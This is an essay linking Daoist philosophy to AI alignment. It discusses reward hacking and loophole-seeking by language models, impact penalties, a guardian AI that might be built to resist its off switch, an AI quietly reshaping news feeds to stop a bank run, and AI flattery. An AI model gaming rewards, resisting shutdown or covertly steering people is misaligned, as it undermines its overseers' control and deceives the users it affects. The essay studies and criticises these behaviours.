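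A larger difference is that a low-impact agent still looks for the highest score it can get, and this kind of search finds solutions such as putting the vase back on the belt. Heavier penalties do not remove the difficulty. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned to find loopholes in systems of rules. Penalties of up to 20 times the normal size, and methods that hold a model close to its earlier behaviour, slowed or narrowed the search for loopholes but did not fundamentally change what the models were trying to maximise.

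Chapter 48 of the *Laozi*, which describes giving something up each day, suggests a different remedy. Someone who followed it would question whether to have a preset end at all, rather than pursue one more gently. The text is not entirely consistent about this, however. Chapter 37 recommends non-coercive action to rulers partly because it leaves nothing undone, and chapter 48 goes on to say that not meddling is the way to win the empire. A cynical reader could take both as advice on getting results, which would make non-coercive action an effective strategy that a penalty might approximate. On Slingerland's reading, no value of λ will capture non-coercive action, because it has no purpose against which it could be scored.

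AI developers cannot fully adopt Slingerland's view, because current training methods need an objective. But they can leave that objective open to revision. D'Ambrosio's work on the *Zhuangzi* supports a version of this approach in which an AI system stays uncertain about what people prefer.

### Technology without a target

Zhu and colleagues, who work in human–computer interaction, look for ways to design technology for personal reflection with fewer preset goals. Such technology includes activity trackers, mood diaries and chatbots that ask people about their lives. Many of these products set a target, such as 10,000 steps a day, or interpret the data for the user and label an afternoon "productive" or "stressed".

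Between March and July 2025 the researchers interviewed 18 people with long or close involvement in Daoism. Eleven were priests, the rest were scholars or practitioners, and two-thirds of the group lived in Singapore. The researchers identified three aspects of Daoist reflection in the interviews, which they called stillness, resonance (attention to one's inner state and to the situation) and emergence (adapting to circumstances and letting meaning arise from them). One participant complained that screen-time figures draw attention to a number and away from the person. The paper presents non-coercive action mainly as an alternative to setting behaviour-change goals.

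The most concrete proposal is a tracker that records a user's data and then deletes it at regular intervals, so that people have to make sense of their own experience. Another is to prompt users to notice bodily sensations instead of asking them analytical questions. The paper offers these as suggestions for designers and does not test whether they help anyone. Automatic deletion also fits poorly with non-coercive action. A user with a heart condition might want the record for a doctor, and erasing it would impose the designer's idea of a good life. Optional deletion would be closer to Liu's rule of leaving things alone when they are going well.

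The paper does draw attention to a kind of influence that impact penalties could easily miss. An AI assistant might leave every file untouched and still keep steering its user towards goals that somebody else has chosen.

### Carlsmith on respect and restraint

Joe Carlsmith's *On green* (2024) connects low-impact AI with a wider attitude of restraint. The essay uses the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering as labels for human motives, with green standing for nature, tradition and a willingness to let things be. Carlsmith suggests that work on "low impact agents" is one of several attempts to formalise green. His model of green wisdom is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea* who lets the rain fall on him when other wizards would use magic to keep it off.

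*On green* sounds Daoist because it often uses "yin" for receptiveness and "yang" for control, but it does not mention Daoism or the *Laozi*. The most likely connection is Le Guin, who published her own English version of the *Laozi* in 1997. The essay is evidence that a writer on AI risk arrived at an attitude similar to Daoism, but calling it a Daoist argument about AI is an interpretation.

Carlsmith thinks green includes a kind of respect, as well as useful reminders that people are often ignorant, break moral rules or lack the power to get what they want. For example, casually cutting down an ancient redwood for timber seems wrong even to someone who sets aside the tree's usefulness, its ecosystem and whether trees are conscious.

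If ignorance is the only reason for restraint, an AI system should interfere more as its predictions improve, but respect, if it is also a reason, still applies however good the predictions become. Carlsmith suspects that people with very great power would need green even more. But the essay does not define respect, and Carlsmith grants that the idea may be confused.

Carlsmith also raises a doubt that applies to the inaction baseline. Treating harm one causes as worse than harm one allows gives special weight to whatever would have happened anyway. But chance or brute power may have determined that outcome, and it is unclear why that deserves deference. Appealing to nature does not help, because human actions, including the felling of redwoods, are part of nature too. Carlsmith accepts the distinction between doing and allowing as a practical guide but is wary of treating it as important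 in itself. The inaction baseline is also easier to defend on practical grounds, because an AI system's designers will often be wrong about what would be an improvement.

### When someone needs help

Restraint looks much worse when someone is in danger. In a well-known Chinese story, Sima Guang, later a famous historian, smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) turned the story into an experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. Their simulated agent earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and could smash any vat it stood next to. In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside stood on the shortest route.

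| What the agent was trained on | Rescue rate |
|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 98.7% |
| Goal reward and side-effect penalty | 0.3% |
| Goal reward, side-effect penalty and empathy term | 99.8% |

The rescue rate in the first row is high only because the vat was in the agent's way and the agent broke it. When the researchers moved the person off the route, the rate fell to zero. The impact penalty kept the agent from breaking the vat, which left the person trapped inside. Adding the empathy term, which estimates another's situation from the agent's own experience of being trapped, restored the rescues without making the agent destructive. When the vat was empty, the fully trained agent left it whole 99.2% of the time, and in a different layout it took a longer route to avoid breaking an empty vat next to the occupied one. The experiment used a very simple world, and its designers knew in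 advance what the emergency would be, but it clearly shows that an impact penalty includes no concern for people unless someone adds it.

Daoists can answer the charge that they would have left the child in the vat. Liu's second characteristic allows necessary action if it is unselfish. In chapter 27 of the *Laozi*, the sage is good at saving people and abandons no one. Breaking the vat also uses force on the vat, not on the child, who is then free to leave. Chapter 64 advises dealing with problems before they arise, which here would have meant putting a lid on the vat. But in chapter 5, the sage treats the people as straw dogs, ritual objects that were thrown away after use. Many readers take that line to mean impartiality rather than cruelty, but even then it gives little support for rescue.

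The reply is weaker when suffering is constant and nobody agrees on what counts as an emergency. Carlsmith quotes a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a character accuses wizards of talking about balance only when they "don't want to bother" helping the poor and the sick. Carlsmith partly sympathises with this and asks whether green can even explain why it is right to cure cancer. The *Laozi* blames hunger on rulers who tax too much, but restraint by rulers would not cure cancer.

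Much therefore depends on how an AI system would judge that action was necessary, since it would interfere all the time if its threshold were too low and let people die if it were too high. None of the four chapters contains a rule for this. Asking first is a good compromise when delay does little harm, as with Alice's two emails, but it would not have saved the child in the vat.

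## Ruling by not interfering

In the *Laozi*, the ruler needs restraint more than anyone else. Chapter 17 ranks rulers by what their subjects think of them. People barely know that the best ruler exists. They love and praise the next best, fear the one after that and despise the worst. When the best ruler's work succeeds, the people believe they did it themselves. James Legge's 1891 translation, *The Tao-te Ching*, presents this as a history of decline from a golden age, but the ranking is the same.

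Chapter 57 of the Daodejing argues that people grow poorer as prohibitions multiply, that thieves multiply as laws do, and that profitable tools and clever skills add to the disorder. When a sage stops acting, keeps still and shows no ambition, the people reform, behave correctly and grow rich by themselves. Chapter 60 compares governing a great state to cooking small fish, which, on the usual explanation, fall apart if the cook keeps turning them.

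### Do people order themselves?

The argument depends on the premises that people left alone will live in good order and that rulers who intervene cause the trouble they are trying to fix.

Modern libertarians like chapter 57 of the *Laozi*, which Libertarianism.org's *Lao-Tzu Argues for Liberty in Ancient China* introduces as a plea for letting people manage their own affairs. But the sage in that chapter also blames profitable tools for disorder, which an admirer of free markets would be unlikely to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces political decline in the *Laozi* to excessive desire, so the case for leaving people alone is about people who want little, ideally in the small country of chapter 80. Herders who have shared a pasture for generations may need no magistrate, but merchants who will never meet again have less to hold them to a bargain. The Warring States had no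 effective ruler above them and did not settle into peace, and the Mohists concluded that people need a single authority.

The second premise has some merit. A ban on gathering firewood in a royal forest turns villagers into thieves and leaves them poorer. But a ruler whose land has many thieves also has reason to pass many laws, so finding many laws and many thieves together does not show which came first. A fair test would compare one place before and after its ruler repealed a law. Chapter 58 adds that nobody knows whether misery or happiness will come in the end, which is as good a reason to doubt the results of doing nothing as the results of interfering.

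The state of Qin is a hard case for chapter 57. In the fourth century BCE its minister Shang Yang rewarded farming and fighting, and tried to block every other way of getting ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* credits his reforms with making Qin arguably the most formidable military machine in China's history. Qin had conquered its rivals by 221 BCE, but its dynasty fell about three years after the First Emperor died in 210. Chinese historians have usually blamed its cruelty, and Watson, in *Han Feizi*, thinks they are partly right, but he also points to old local loyalties and the cost of the emperor's projects. Strict laws had made Qin strong for more than a century, though people in a strong state can still be poor and frightened.

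### Keeping the people without knowledge

If people order themselves only when they want little, a ruler may be tempted to make sure they want little. In chapter 3, the sage "empties their minds, fills their bellies, weakens their wills, and strengthens their bones". He keeps the people without knowledge or desire, and stops anyone who has knowledge from acting on it. According to chapter 65, the ancient masters of the *dao* kept people simple instead of enlightening them, because people who know a lot are hard to govern. In chapter 36, someone who means to weaken a rival first makes him stronger, and someone who means to rob him first gives him presents. The chapter ends with a warning not to show the people the instruments of the state.

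Defenders of the book reply that "knowledge" here means scheming. In chapter 65, a ruler who governs by cleverness is a scourge, so he has to give up knowledge too, and the speaker of chapter 20 calls his own mind stupid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards reading the call for ignorance as a deliberate provocation, but allows that the author may literally have wanted an ignorant public in order to control it better. The lines in chapter 36 about weakening a rival may only describe how one extreme naturally turns into the other. Chapter 3 is harder to defend, because there the sage acts on other people's minds and plans how to deal with those who know too much.

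Emptying people's minds also undermines the attractive ideal in chapter 49, where the sage has no fixed mind of his own and takes the people's mind as his. A ruler who empties people's minds and then defers to them is deferring to views he helped shape. An AI system that learned what its users wanted while also choosing what they read could end up doing the same.

### Han Feizi's hidden ruler

Han Fei (died 233 BCE), a prince of the state of Han, belonged to the Legalists, who wanted rulers to govern through strict laws and reliable punishments. His book, the *Han Feizi*, describes an autocrat in the language Daoists used for the sage.

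Its fifth chapter explains the method, by which the ruler "reposes in nonaction above, and below his ministers tremble with fear". He waits, empty and still, and hides what he wants so that his ministers can't pretend to be whatever would please him. Each minister proposes a task. The ruler assigns it and later compares the result with the proposal, rewarding a match and punishing a mismatch, even when the minister has done more than he promised. The ruler gives each office to one man and keeps the men from talking to one another.

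The ruler manages officials through special techniques and controls everyone else through law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Han Fei thought laws worked best when they were clear, but wanted the techniques kept hidden. Watson suggests that a writer like Han Fei would borrow from Daoism because Legalists rejected appeals to religion and morality but still needed some way to glorify the ruler. Two other chapters of the *Han Feizi* interpret passages of the *Laozi* as political advice, though later scholars probably wrote these chapters.

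| | *Laozi* | *Han Feizi* |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The sage claims none | The ruler takes it, and ministers take the blame |
| Fear | A feared ruler ranks third out of four | Ministers should tremble |
| Law | More laws bring more thieves | Strict law orders the whole population |
| Concealment | The people should not see the instruments of the state | Ministers should not see the ruler's desires or methods |

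Han Fei reversed the *Laozi*'s positions on credit, fear and law, but the text does contain a precedent for concealment, so his version is not simply a distortion.

Graham remarked that "an elementary computer" could perform all of the ruler's functions in this system. He was arguing that the ministers did the real ruling, not proposing that a computer should rule. Still, a machine could compare results with proposals, and it would have no facial expressions to reveal its wishes. An AI system able to read every report would also avoid the human ruler's main weakness, which was that he could not check everything himself and had to depend on his ministers.

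### Government by inaction under the early Han

Huang-Lao thought, which rose after the Qin dynasty fell, was the nearest thing to a historical trial of ruling by not interfering. Its name comes from the mythical Yellow Emperor (Huangdi) and Laozi. According to The Golden Elixir's *Huang-Lao Taoism*, it combined government by non-coercive action with self-cultivation by the ruler and policies timed to natural cycles such as the seasons. A cult of the two figures dominated Chinese officialdom under the Han, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

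Cao Shen was the best-known practitioner of ruling by not interfering. According to the Chinese Text Project, he consulted Confucian scholars while governing Qi, was unimpressed, and then took advice from Gai Gong, a Huang-Lao teacher. He became chancellor of the empire in 193 BCE and left his predecessor's system unchanged. He also drank, and when officials came to complain that he was neglecting his duties, he poured them strong liquor until they were too drunk to raise the subject, as described in a passage translated in Frog in Well's *Management by Hard Liquor* (2009).

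The reigns of the emperors Wen and Jing, from 180 to 141 BCE, are traditionally remembered as a golden age of thrift, light taxes and stability. The period also had troubles, including a revolt by seven kingdoms in 154 BCE that Jing put down by force.

Cao Shen left the government alone more than he did the people, who still lived under criminal laws. Within about ten years of his appointment, someone buried a set of legal texts in a tomb at Zhangjiashan, in Hubei. *Types of Punishments and Associated Crimes in the Zhangjiashan Legal Texts* (Barbieri-Low and Yates, 2015) lists offences that include conspiring to kill, injuring someone in a fight and keeping poisoned arrows. For some crimes, the state also impounded a free man's wife, children and property.

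Emperor Wen also intervened by reforming the law. Ma (2024) examines newly published legal documents and finds that the emperor's penal reform made the grades of punishment for illicit profit more systematic and matched them to new fixed terms. Ma uses the reform to reconsider the old view that the Han merely continued Qin institutions. Some of what people admired about the period may therefore have come from new legislation. Cao (2018) finds that Huang-Lao thinkers intended non-coercive action to protect the monarch's authority while capable officials did the work, an approach that had much in common with Legalism.

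The early Han also has no comparison case, and the country would probably have recovered from years of civil war under any government that kept the peace and moderated its demands. The period offers little evidence that fewer laws make fewer thieves. It does support the more modest claim that a government can do well by starting little new, as long as a working legal system is already in place.

The restraint did not last either. Emperor Wu, who came to power in 141 BCE, adopted Confucianism as official doctrine, and Huang-Lao ideas faded from the court. He spent his thrifty predecessors' reserves on large wars.

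### An AI that only keeps the peace

Suppose a very powerful AI system prevented war and mass killing but otherwise left people alone. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel explored a related idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His "nanny" would watch the whole world, hold back dangerous technologies and eventually hand over control. It would also try to abolish disease and scarcity, so its role would be far from minimal.

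The physicist Max Tegmark came closer in *Life 3.0* (2017), which lists possible futures without recommending them. In one, a "gatekeeper" AI interferes only as much as needed to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. In another, a "protector god" AI helps people so discreetly that many doubt it exists, much like the best ruler in chapter 17 of the *Laozi*. This comparison is an inference.

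Both men have since worked on other things. Goertzel helped found SingularityNET, which promotes decentralised AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

A guardian would make the first premise of chapter 57 easier to accept. If it removed the danger of war, people would only have to settle the smaller quarrels that custom and courts can handle. But an AI system that gives few orders may still have to watch everyone. To stop someone from making a deadly virus in a garage, it would have to know what people do in their garages. People might go years without hearing from it while it watched them more closely than Qin watched any of its subjects.

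The off switch is another difficulty. Anyone planning an attack would want to disable the guardian first, so its designers would have a reason to make it resist being switched off. That conflicts with Nayebi's design for a corrigible agent, which puts deference to people and a working off switch above the task. If the guardian stays under human control, its restraint could still end, as restraint did under Emperor Wu, because whoever can retrain it also inherits all its power to watch and act.

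### Restraint and hidden steering

A ruler who leaves people alone can look exactly like one who steers them with great skill, because in both cases nobody receives an order and everyone believes they acted for themselves. But if people began to head somewhere else, the first ruler would still leave them alone as long as they kept the peace, while the second would change what people saw until they turned back.

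Testers with access to the system could check for this by running copies of it with simulated populations that lean in different directions and seeing whether it pushes them all towards the same result. Most citizens could not run such a test and would need other protections.

Disclosure is the most important of these. If the guardian has to publish its rules and a record of its actions, people can ask whether its influence would still work once they knew about it. A speed limit works when everyone knows about it, but a secretly weighted news feed might stop working if its readers found out. The right to leave also helps, because investigators can compare people who get their news elsewhere with everyone else. The comparison is imperfect, since those who leave may have thought differently to begin with, but if the guardian controlled every channel, there would be nobody to compare. An off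 switch lets people act on what they find, but it depends on disclosure, because they are unlikely to use it against influence they have never noticed.

This departs from the ideal in chapter 17, because people who read a guardian's reports know that they have a ruler. The best compromise is a guardian that people can ignore on most days but can inspect whenever they like. The guardian can still keep some of its methods secret, as Han Fei wanted. For example, a bank inspector does not have to announce the day of a visit, as long as the public knows that inspectors exist and what powers they have.

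### A quiet way to stop a bank run

Banks are a good test of the difference. In an invented example, a bank owes its depositors 100 million. It has 10 million in cash and loans that will bring in 95 million if it waits, but only 60 million if it sells them in a hurry. The bank is sound, because its 105 million covers what it owes. But if all the depositors want their money at once, it can raise only 70 million, and those at the back of the queue lose 30 million between them. So anyone who expects the others to withdraw their money has a reason to withdraw first.

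If a false rumour about a bank began to spread on a Friday, an AI system that runs the country's news feeds could show it to fewer people and move a reassuring article higher up, without publishing anything untrue. On Monday there would be no queue to withdraw money, and nobody would know that one might have formed.

The outcome is good, and chapter 64 recommends dealing with trouble while it is small. But the system still interfered, because it picked a result and then worked out what people should read to produce it. It also had to be right about the bank. If the loans will bring in only 80 million, the bank is 10 million short however long it waits. Calming the readers then keeps their money in the bank while better-informed depositors withdraw theirs in full, so the readers bear the loss and never learn why they stayed.

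Even a system that judged banks perfectly could use the same method on a strike or an election, and outsiders would struggle to tell when it had. If people found out, they would start to distrust calm headlines, and the next bank run might be faster. In chapter 17 of the Daodejing, rulers who lack faith receive none from the people.

The system could help more openly by publishing the bank's figures, marking the rumour as unconfirmed or alerting the central bank. If the central bank lent the sound bank 90 million against its loans, the bank could pay everyone. Deposit insurance, set up in advance, would remove most people's reason to join a run while leaving them free to withdraw their money, although it requires the kind of legislation that chapter 57 warns against.

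Openness can backfire, since news of an emergency loan may start the panic the loan was meant to prevent. In autumn 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent tens of billions of pounds to two large banks, and it disclosed the loans about a year later. That delay is defensible, because officials answerable to Parliament made the decision and the public eventually learned of it. The officials hid the loans but did not manipulate the news people read. An AI system could work under similar conditions, with such officials approving its actions and a complete log published on a fixed date. These conditions would protect the public much less if the system were shaping what people read, because the officials approving its actions would be reading the same feeds.

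## Zhuangzi's doubts about fixed moral rules

Anyone who steers other people for their own good must assume they know what is good for those people. Chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi* attacks this assumption. Its main targets are the Confucians and the Mohists, who disagreed about right and wrong but both thought there was a correct answer. Confucians expected a person of trained feeling to find it, while Mohists relied on public standards. Some scholars have doubted that Zhuang Zhou wrote the chapter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham replied that whoever wrote it is the person readers should think of as Zhuangzi.

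### The arguments of chapter 2

One argument depends on a pair of words. *Shi* means "this" and also "right", and *fei* means "not this" and also "wrong". With the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A thing is "this" to someone standing near it and "that" to someone further off, and neither speaker has made a mistake.
2. Judgements of right and wrong also depend on a position, which consists of what a person has learned and already accepted.
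3. Nobody can judge without a position. A verdict that came before any learning would be like leaving for the land of Yue today and arriving yesterday.
4. Nature gave rise to every position and takes no side among them.
5. So when Confucians affirm what Mohists deny, neither group can show that nature is on its side.

In the dispute over funerals, for example, Confucians wanted elaborate burials and three years of mourning. A Mohist who weighed the costs and benefits would readily reject these practices, while a Confucian appalled by such calculation would have no doubt about keeping them. Each could defend their way of deciding only by appealing to another, which would also need a defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the chapter's doubts to this regress, which human lives are too short to complete.

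The comparison of moral words to "this" and "that" is weaker than the regress argument. Two people who say "this" about different cups are not disagreeing, but a Confucian and a Mohist arguing over the same funeral are, so moral words can't work exactly as "this" and "that" do.

Another passage in chapter 2 questions whether winning an argument makes someone right. The winner may only be the better talker, so the debaters look for a judge. But a judge who already agrees with one of them, with both or with neither cannot settle the matter. The Later Mohists, who wrote the school's works on logic, had held that if one person calls an animal an ox and another denies it, one of them must win, because one of them has the facts right. Chapter 2 replies that a person can win an argument and still be wrong.

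Zhuangzi's list of judges leaves out someone who has not yet made up her mind. Her upbringing would still influence her, so she would not be perfectly neutral. But a judge who has no stake in the case and must give reasons is better than the defendant's brother. The argument shows that no judge can guarantee the truth, but not that all judges are equally bad.

In a third passage, Gaptooth asks Wang Ni whether he knows of anything that all creatures agree is right. Wang Ni says he has no way of knowing. He points out that people get bad backs from sleeping in the damp and tremble in treetops, while eels and monkeys have no such trouble. Deer eat grass, owls enjoy mice, and fish dive to the bottom at the sight of women whom men find beautiful. He asks which of these creatures knows the right place to live, the right food or true beauty, and concludes that right and wrong seem just as tangled.

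Zhuangzi's examples are better than his conclusion. Wang Ni plainly does know that damp is bad for people and harmless to eels. Different things are good for different creatures, and people can often find out what they are. Owls and deer eat different foods, but that is not a disagreement like the ones people have about war. Still, a rule that classes damp places as bad without specifying for whom is a poor rule, and many moral rules have this fault.

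The same chapter has a story about a keeper who offers his monkeys three nuts in the morning and four in the evening. They are furious, so he offers four in the morning and three in the evening, and they are delighted, although the total is still seven. The writer approves of the keeper, who goes along with the monkeys' view without giving up his own. He is a less reassuring model for an AI system, because if the monkeys cared only about the morning, a keeper could have pleased them with fewer nuts overall by offering four and then two.

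### The seabird

In chapter 18 of the *Zhuangzi*, a seabird lands on the outskirts of Lu. The marquis who rules there brings it to his ancestral temple, has court music played and serves it an ox, a sheep and a pig. The bird looks dazed and sad, eats and drinks nothing, and dies after three days, which was enough time for the marquis to notice that it was not eating. He was generous, but he had tried to nourish the bird "with what he used for himself", in the translation in the Chinese Text Project's *Perfect Enjoyment*.

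The philosopher Huang Yong finds a solid ethics in such stories, with respect for different ways of life as its most important virtue. His "moral copper rule" is to treat others as they would like to be treated, whereas the golden rule is to treat them as we would like to be treated ourselves. Brys (2024), in *Zhuangzi's "Difference Stories" and Patient Moral Relativism*, describes the obvious objection that someone who is drugged or misinformed may want something harmful. Huang answers that only "rational desires" count, which are those a person forms after learning about the alternatives and comparing them.

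The seabird probably has no rational desires under that definition. Its story would better fit a rule based on the recipient's nature, which Brys notes Huang sometimes uses instead.

Brys doubts that the seabird story makes a moral point. Confucius tells it because his disciple Yan Hui is leaving to lecture the ruler of Qi about the ancient sage kings. Confucius fears that the ruler will find nothing in himself that matches the lecture, grow suspicious and have Yan Hui killed. On this reading, a lecture won't reform this ruler, just as a banquet won't feed a seabird. Brys compares the story to that of Lady Li in chapter 2, which makes no point about whether kidnapping is wrong. Lady Li wept when soldiers captured her and regretted her tears once she was living in a palace.

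Brys is probably right about the text, but the practical lesson does not depend on Huang's theory. Anyone who has decided to help should find out what helps. Developers who trained a chatbot to cheer everyone up could treat a grieving widow much as the marquis treated the bird. Applying the story to chatbots is an inference.

### Four ways to read the doubts

In *Competing interpretations of the inner chapters of the Zhuangzi*, Van Norden lists readings that cannot all be correct. Graham found an ideal observer in the text, Benjamin Schwartz and Lee Yearley two very different kinds of mystic, Chad Hansen a moral relativist, and Paul Kjellberg and Lisa Raphals a relative of the Greek sceptics. In *Relativistic Skepticism in the Zhuangzi*, Hansen recalls that in 1983 he called the state of interpretation "a philosophical scandal".

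Sceptics hold that nobody can be certain which moral judgements are correct. Relativists such as Hansen hold that a judgement is correct only from some standpoint. On the therapeutic reading, Zhuangzi's arguments are meant to treat dogmatism and need not form a doctrine. Kjellberg, Raphals and Eric Schwitzgebel also take this reading, and all three contributed to an anthology that Kjellberg and Ivanhoe edited.

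Perspectivists think that every standpoint reveals some things and hides others, and that people can learn by taking up more of them. Lai, in *Environmental concern*, applies this to human-centred attitudes to nature, and says the mistake is to assume that the human perspective is the only meaningful one. Donald Sturgeon, who calls the *Zhuangzi*'s scepticism "positive", points to a story in chapter 17. The lord of a great river is proud of its size until he reaches the sea. He then thinks he finally understands everything, but the lord of the sea tells him how small the sea is.

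The readings would produce different AI systems. The answers below are invented.

| Reading | How a system might answer "Is it wrong to eat meat?" |
|---|---|
| Sceptical | Nobody can be certain. |
| Relativist | It is wrong by some standards and acceptable by others, and no standard outranks the rest. |
| Perspectivist | A farmer, a nun and a pig would each notice something different, and a good answer takes in all three. |
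| Therapeutic | Why do you need to settle this once and for all? |

The perspectivist reading has the best support, because chapter 2 distinguishes greater from lesser knowledge, and a strict relativist would have little reason to do so. Sturgeon's story is weaker evidence, since it comes from another chapter and perhaps another author.

### Self-refutation and cruelty

The Later Mohists pointed out that anyone who condemns all moral judgement has made a judgement, and so has condemned his own view. This is a good objection to thinkers who wanted people to stop judging altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the *Zhuangzi* accepts the point and makes a smaller claim, that human codes are natural but none is the only one. Someone who holds this view can add that he may be mistaken without contradicting himself.

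Schwitzgebel, in *Death, Self, and Oneness in the Incomprehensible Zhuangzi*, thinks Zhuangzi undermines himself on purpose, to stop readers from treating him as an authority. Zhuangzi "regards himself too as one of the cicadas", the insects in chapter 1 that laugh at a giant bird for flying so far. That explains the style well, but a contradictory claim is still contradictory when its author is being modest. Those who read the text as therapy can reply that it contains no doctrine to refute. They still need to give a reason to think that certainty is an illness, because being certain that one should not push a child into a well seems healthy.

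Cruelty is a harder problem, because a torturer could also call his conduct "this" from where he stands. Wang Ni adds to the difficulty by describing a perfected person who does not feel the cold when great rivers freeze, and to whom life and death make no difference, let alone benefit and harm. It would be alarming to have someone so indifferent to harm caring for patients. Some scholars read the description as a joke about sages, whose advice is of little use to ordinary people.

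The best reply is that views can have equally natural origins without being equally good. People can understand how someone came to a view and still find his reasons careless or dogmatic. Someone who admits that she could be wrong can therefore sincerely condemn torture. A relativist can condemn it too, but if a whole society approves of torture, she can appeal only to her own standpoint against that society's.

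Huang's copper rule condemns torture directly because the victim does not want it, but the torturer does not want to go to prison either. Brys observes that doing something bad for a criminal may still be right. The rule therefore needs some way to weigh one person against another, and the seabird story does not supply one because it involves only one host and one guest.

### D'Ambrosio against prediction and control

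D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, connects Daoism with AI directly, while granting that the two classics have "absolutely nothing to say about AI". The article begins with the promise that AI will find patterns in large amounts of data and use them to predict and control events. Suppose Netflix recommends *Emma* to someone who has watched *Madame Bovary* and *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In D'Ambrosio's account, Netflix has only found that people who watched the first two films tended to watch the third, not that she likes period dramas. It also predicts only that she will click on *Emma* if she is shown it, and showing it to her helps make the prediction true. The sociologist Sarah Brayne found the same circularity in policing, where software sends officers to an area, they find crime there, and their reports are used in the next prediction.

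D'Ambrosio compares this ambition with Confucian ethics. In the *Analects*, a disciple of Confucius observes that people who respect their parents and elder brothers seldom rebel. On this account, virtues make people easier to predict. Daoist texts offer looser guidance, such as the advice that forcing things tends to backfire. The *Laozi* also contains predictions, such as that people will reform if the ruler leaves them alone, but D'Ambrosio calls these paradoxical. The historian Michael Nylan commented on a draft that much of this suits the *Laozi* better than the *Zhuangzi*, and D'Ambrosio largely agrees. The article's examples from the *Zhuangzi* are the giant bird, which flies very high and sees little but blue, and a gardener who refuses a labour-saving device.

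Its boldest claim is that "AI itself is an ethic". People who adopt an ethical theory settle in advance what matters. Consequentialists look at results, for example, and care ethicists look at relationships and feelings. D'Ambrosio argues that AI also limits in advance what can matter, because it can process only what someone has put into mathematical form. To build privacy into an AI system, someone has to find a formula for privacy. One such formula, differential privacy, compares what someone could learn from a dataset with and without one person's record. It is precise, but it has little to do with other kinds of privacy, such as a friend keeping a secret.

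The economist Joshua Gans gave his daughter a sweet whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she made him drink more water to earn more sweets. The writer Brian Christian suggests taking sweets away when she makes him drink extra water, so that repeating the trick earns her nothing. D'Ambrosio objects that this fixes one incentive with another and does not teach her to be a kind sister.

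The claim about ethics is partly right. An objective favours some things over others, and calling it mathematical does not make it neutral. But developers could use the same mathematics to build a system that helps tenants stay in their homes or one that helps landlords evict them. If both systems have the same ethic, the word "ethic" no longer refers to what most people worry about.

### How well this fits current AI

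D'Ambrosio's account of the technology needs correcting. Language models produce text piece by piece, and developers first train them to predict the next piece. Developers then train them further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. A model's answer is therefore not just a forecast of what people would have written. Not all AI depends on records of human behaviour either, since chess programs have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves. D'Ambrosio also equates deep learning with learning that needs no human supervision, but the article's own example, in which people label pictures "cat" or "dog", is supervised learning.

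The article's claim that AI leaves little room for ambiguity is truer of a criminal risk score than of a chatbot. A current chatbot can explain why the same joke would be funny at a wedding and cruel at a funeral. Its workings are numerical, but numbers can represent ambiguity, just as a digital recording can capture someone hesitating.

The warning about circular predictions still holds for recommendations and policing. A similar problem arises in newer training methods, because a model rewarded for answers that people like may learn to flatter them. D'Ambrosio's best question is why a court wants a sentencing tool at all. The court should ask this before making the tool fairer, whatever technology the tool uses.

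### Uncertainty that lasts

D'Ambrosio's most concrete suggestion modifies a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's machine aims only to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. D'Ambrosio thinks it cannot find loopholes because it has no goal to maximise at the start, but satisfying preferences is already a goal, and the easiest way to achieve it might be to change what people want. The article's two amendments are more useful. The machine should remain uncertain, and it should be open to "simply enhancing" preferences instead of maximising their satisfaction.

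An invented example shows why lasting uncertainty matters. An AI assistant learns that a user's meeting has moved and has to decide whether to cancel her hotel. Cancelling is worth 10 if she wants it and costs 30 if she doesn't. Asking first costs 1 for the interruption, and the assistant then cancels only if she agrees. If *p* is the probability that she wants to cancel:

value of cancelling without asking = 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30

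value of asking first = 10*p* − 1

Asking is better than cancelling as long as *p* is below about 97%. At 90%, asking scores 8 and cancelling scores 6. At 99%, asking scores 8.9 and cancelling scores 9.6. A machine that is uncertain only at the start will ask less and less as it learns. If it has learned something false, she loses the chance to correct it before it acts.

Developers could cap the machine's confidence at 95%, but then it would still ask about the hundredth identical booking. A better reason for lasting doubt is that people change, so the machine could give old evidence less weight and check again from time to time, especially when a mistake would be expensive.

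"Enhancing" is harder to interpret. If it means satisfying people's preferences reasonably well without trying to get the highest score, it could make the machine less likely to look for loopholes. If it means improving the preferences themselves, the machine would have to decide which ones are better, which would put it back in the marquis's position.

### Changing standpoint and refusing firmly

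Chapter 2 also suggests how an AI system might handle moral disagreement, though this inference goes beyond D'Ambrosio's article. Suppose a brother and sister ask a chatbot how much to spend on their grandmother's funeral. A system with a single moral code would give every family much the same answer, but one that could change standpoint would explain why a plain funeral seems sensible to the sister and shameful to the brother, and then ask what their grandmother wanted.

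The danger is that an AI system adopts each user's standpoint and tells them they are right. It would then be as useless as a judge who already agrees with one side. A better system would also consider people outside the conversation, who may sometimes have much more to lose than the user.

Developers could instead give the system several moral theories, assign each a weight, and have it choose the action with the highest weighted total. But someone has to set the weights, and chapter 2 gives good reason to doubt that anyone could do so neutrally. Publishing the weights and allowing people to challenge them would help, just as it helps when a judge explains a ruling.

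A system trained to hold its views loosely could still firmly refuse a harmful request, because it can doubt a moral theory without doubting that a particular act is wrong. Someone may be unsure whether poisoning a reservoir is wrong because of the deaths, the broken duty or the malice, and still be certain that it is wrong. Confucians and Mohists disagreed about funerals, but neither would have defended poisoning a reservoir.

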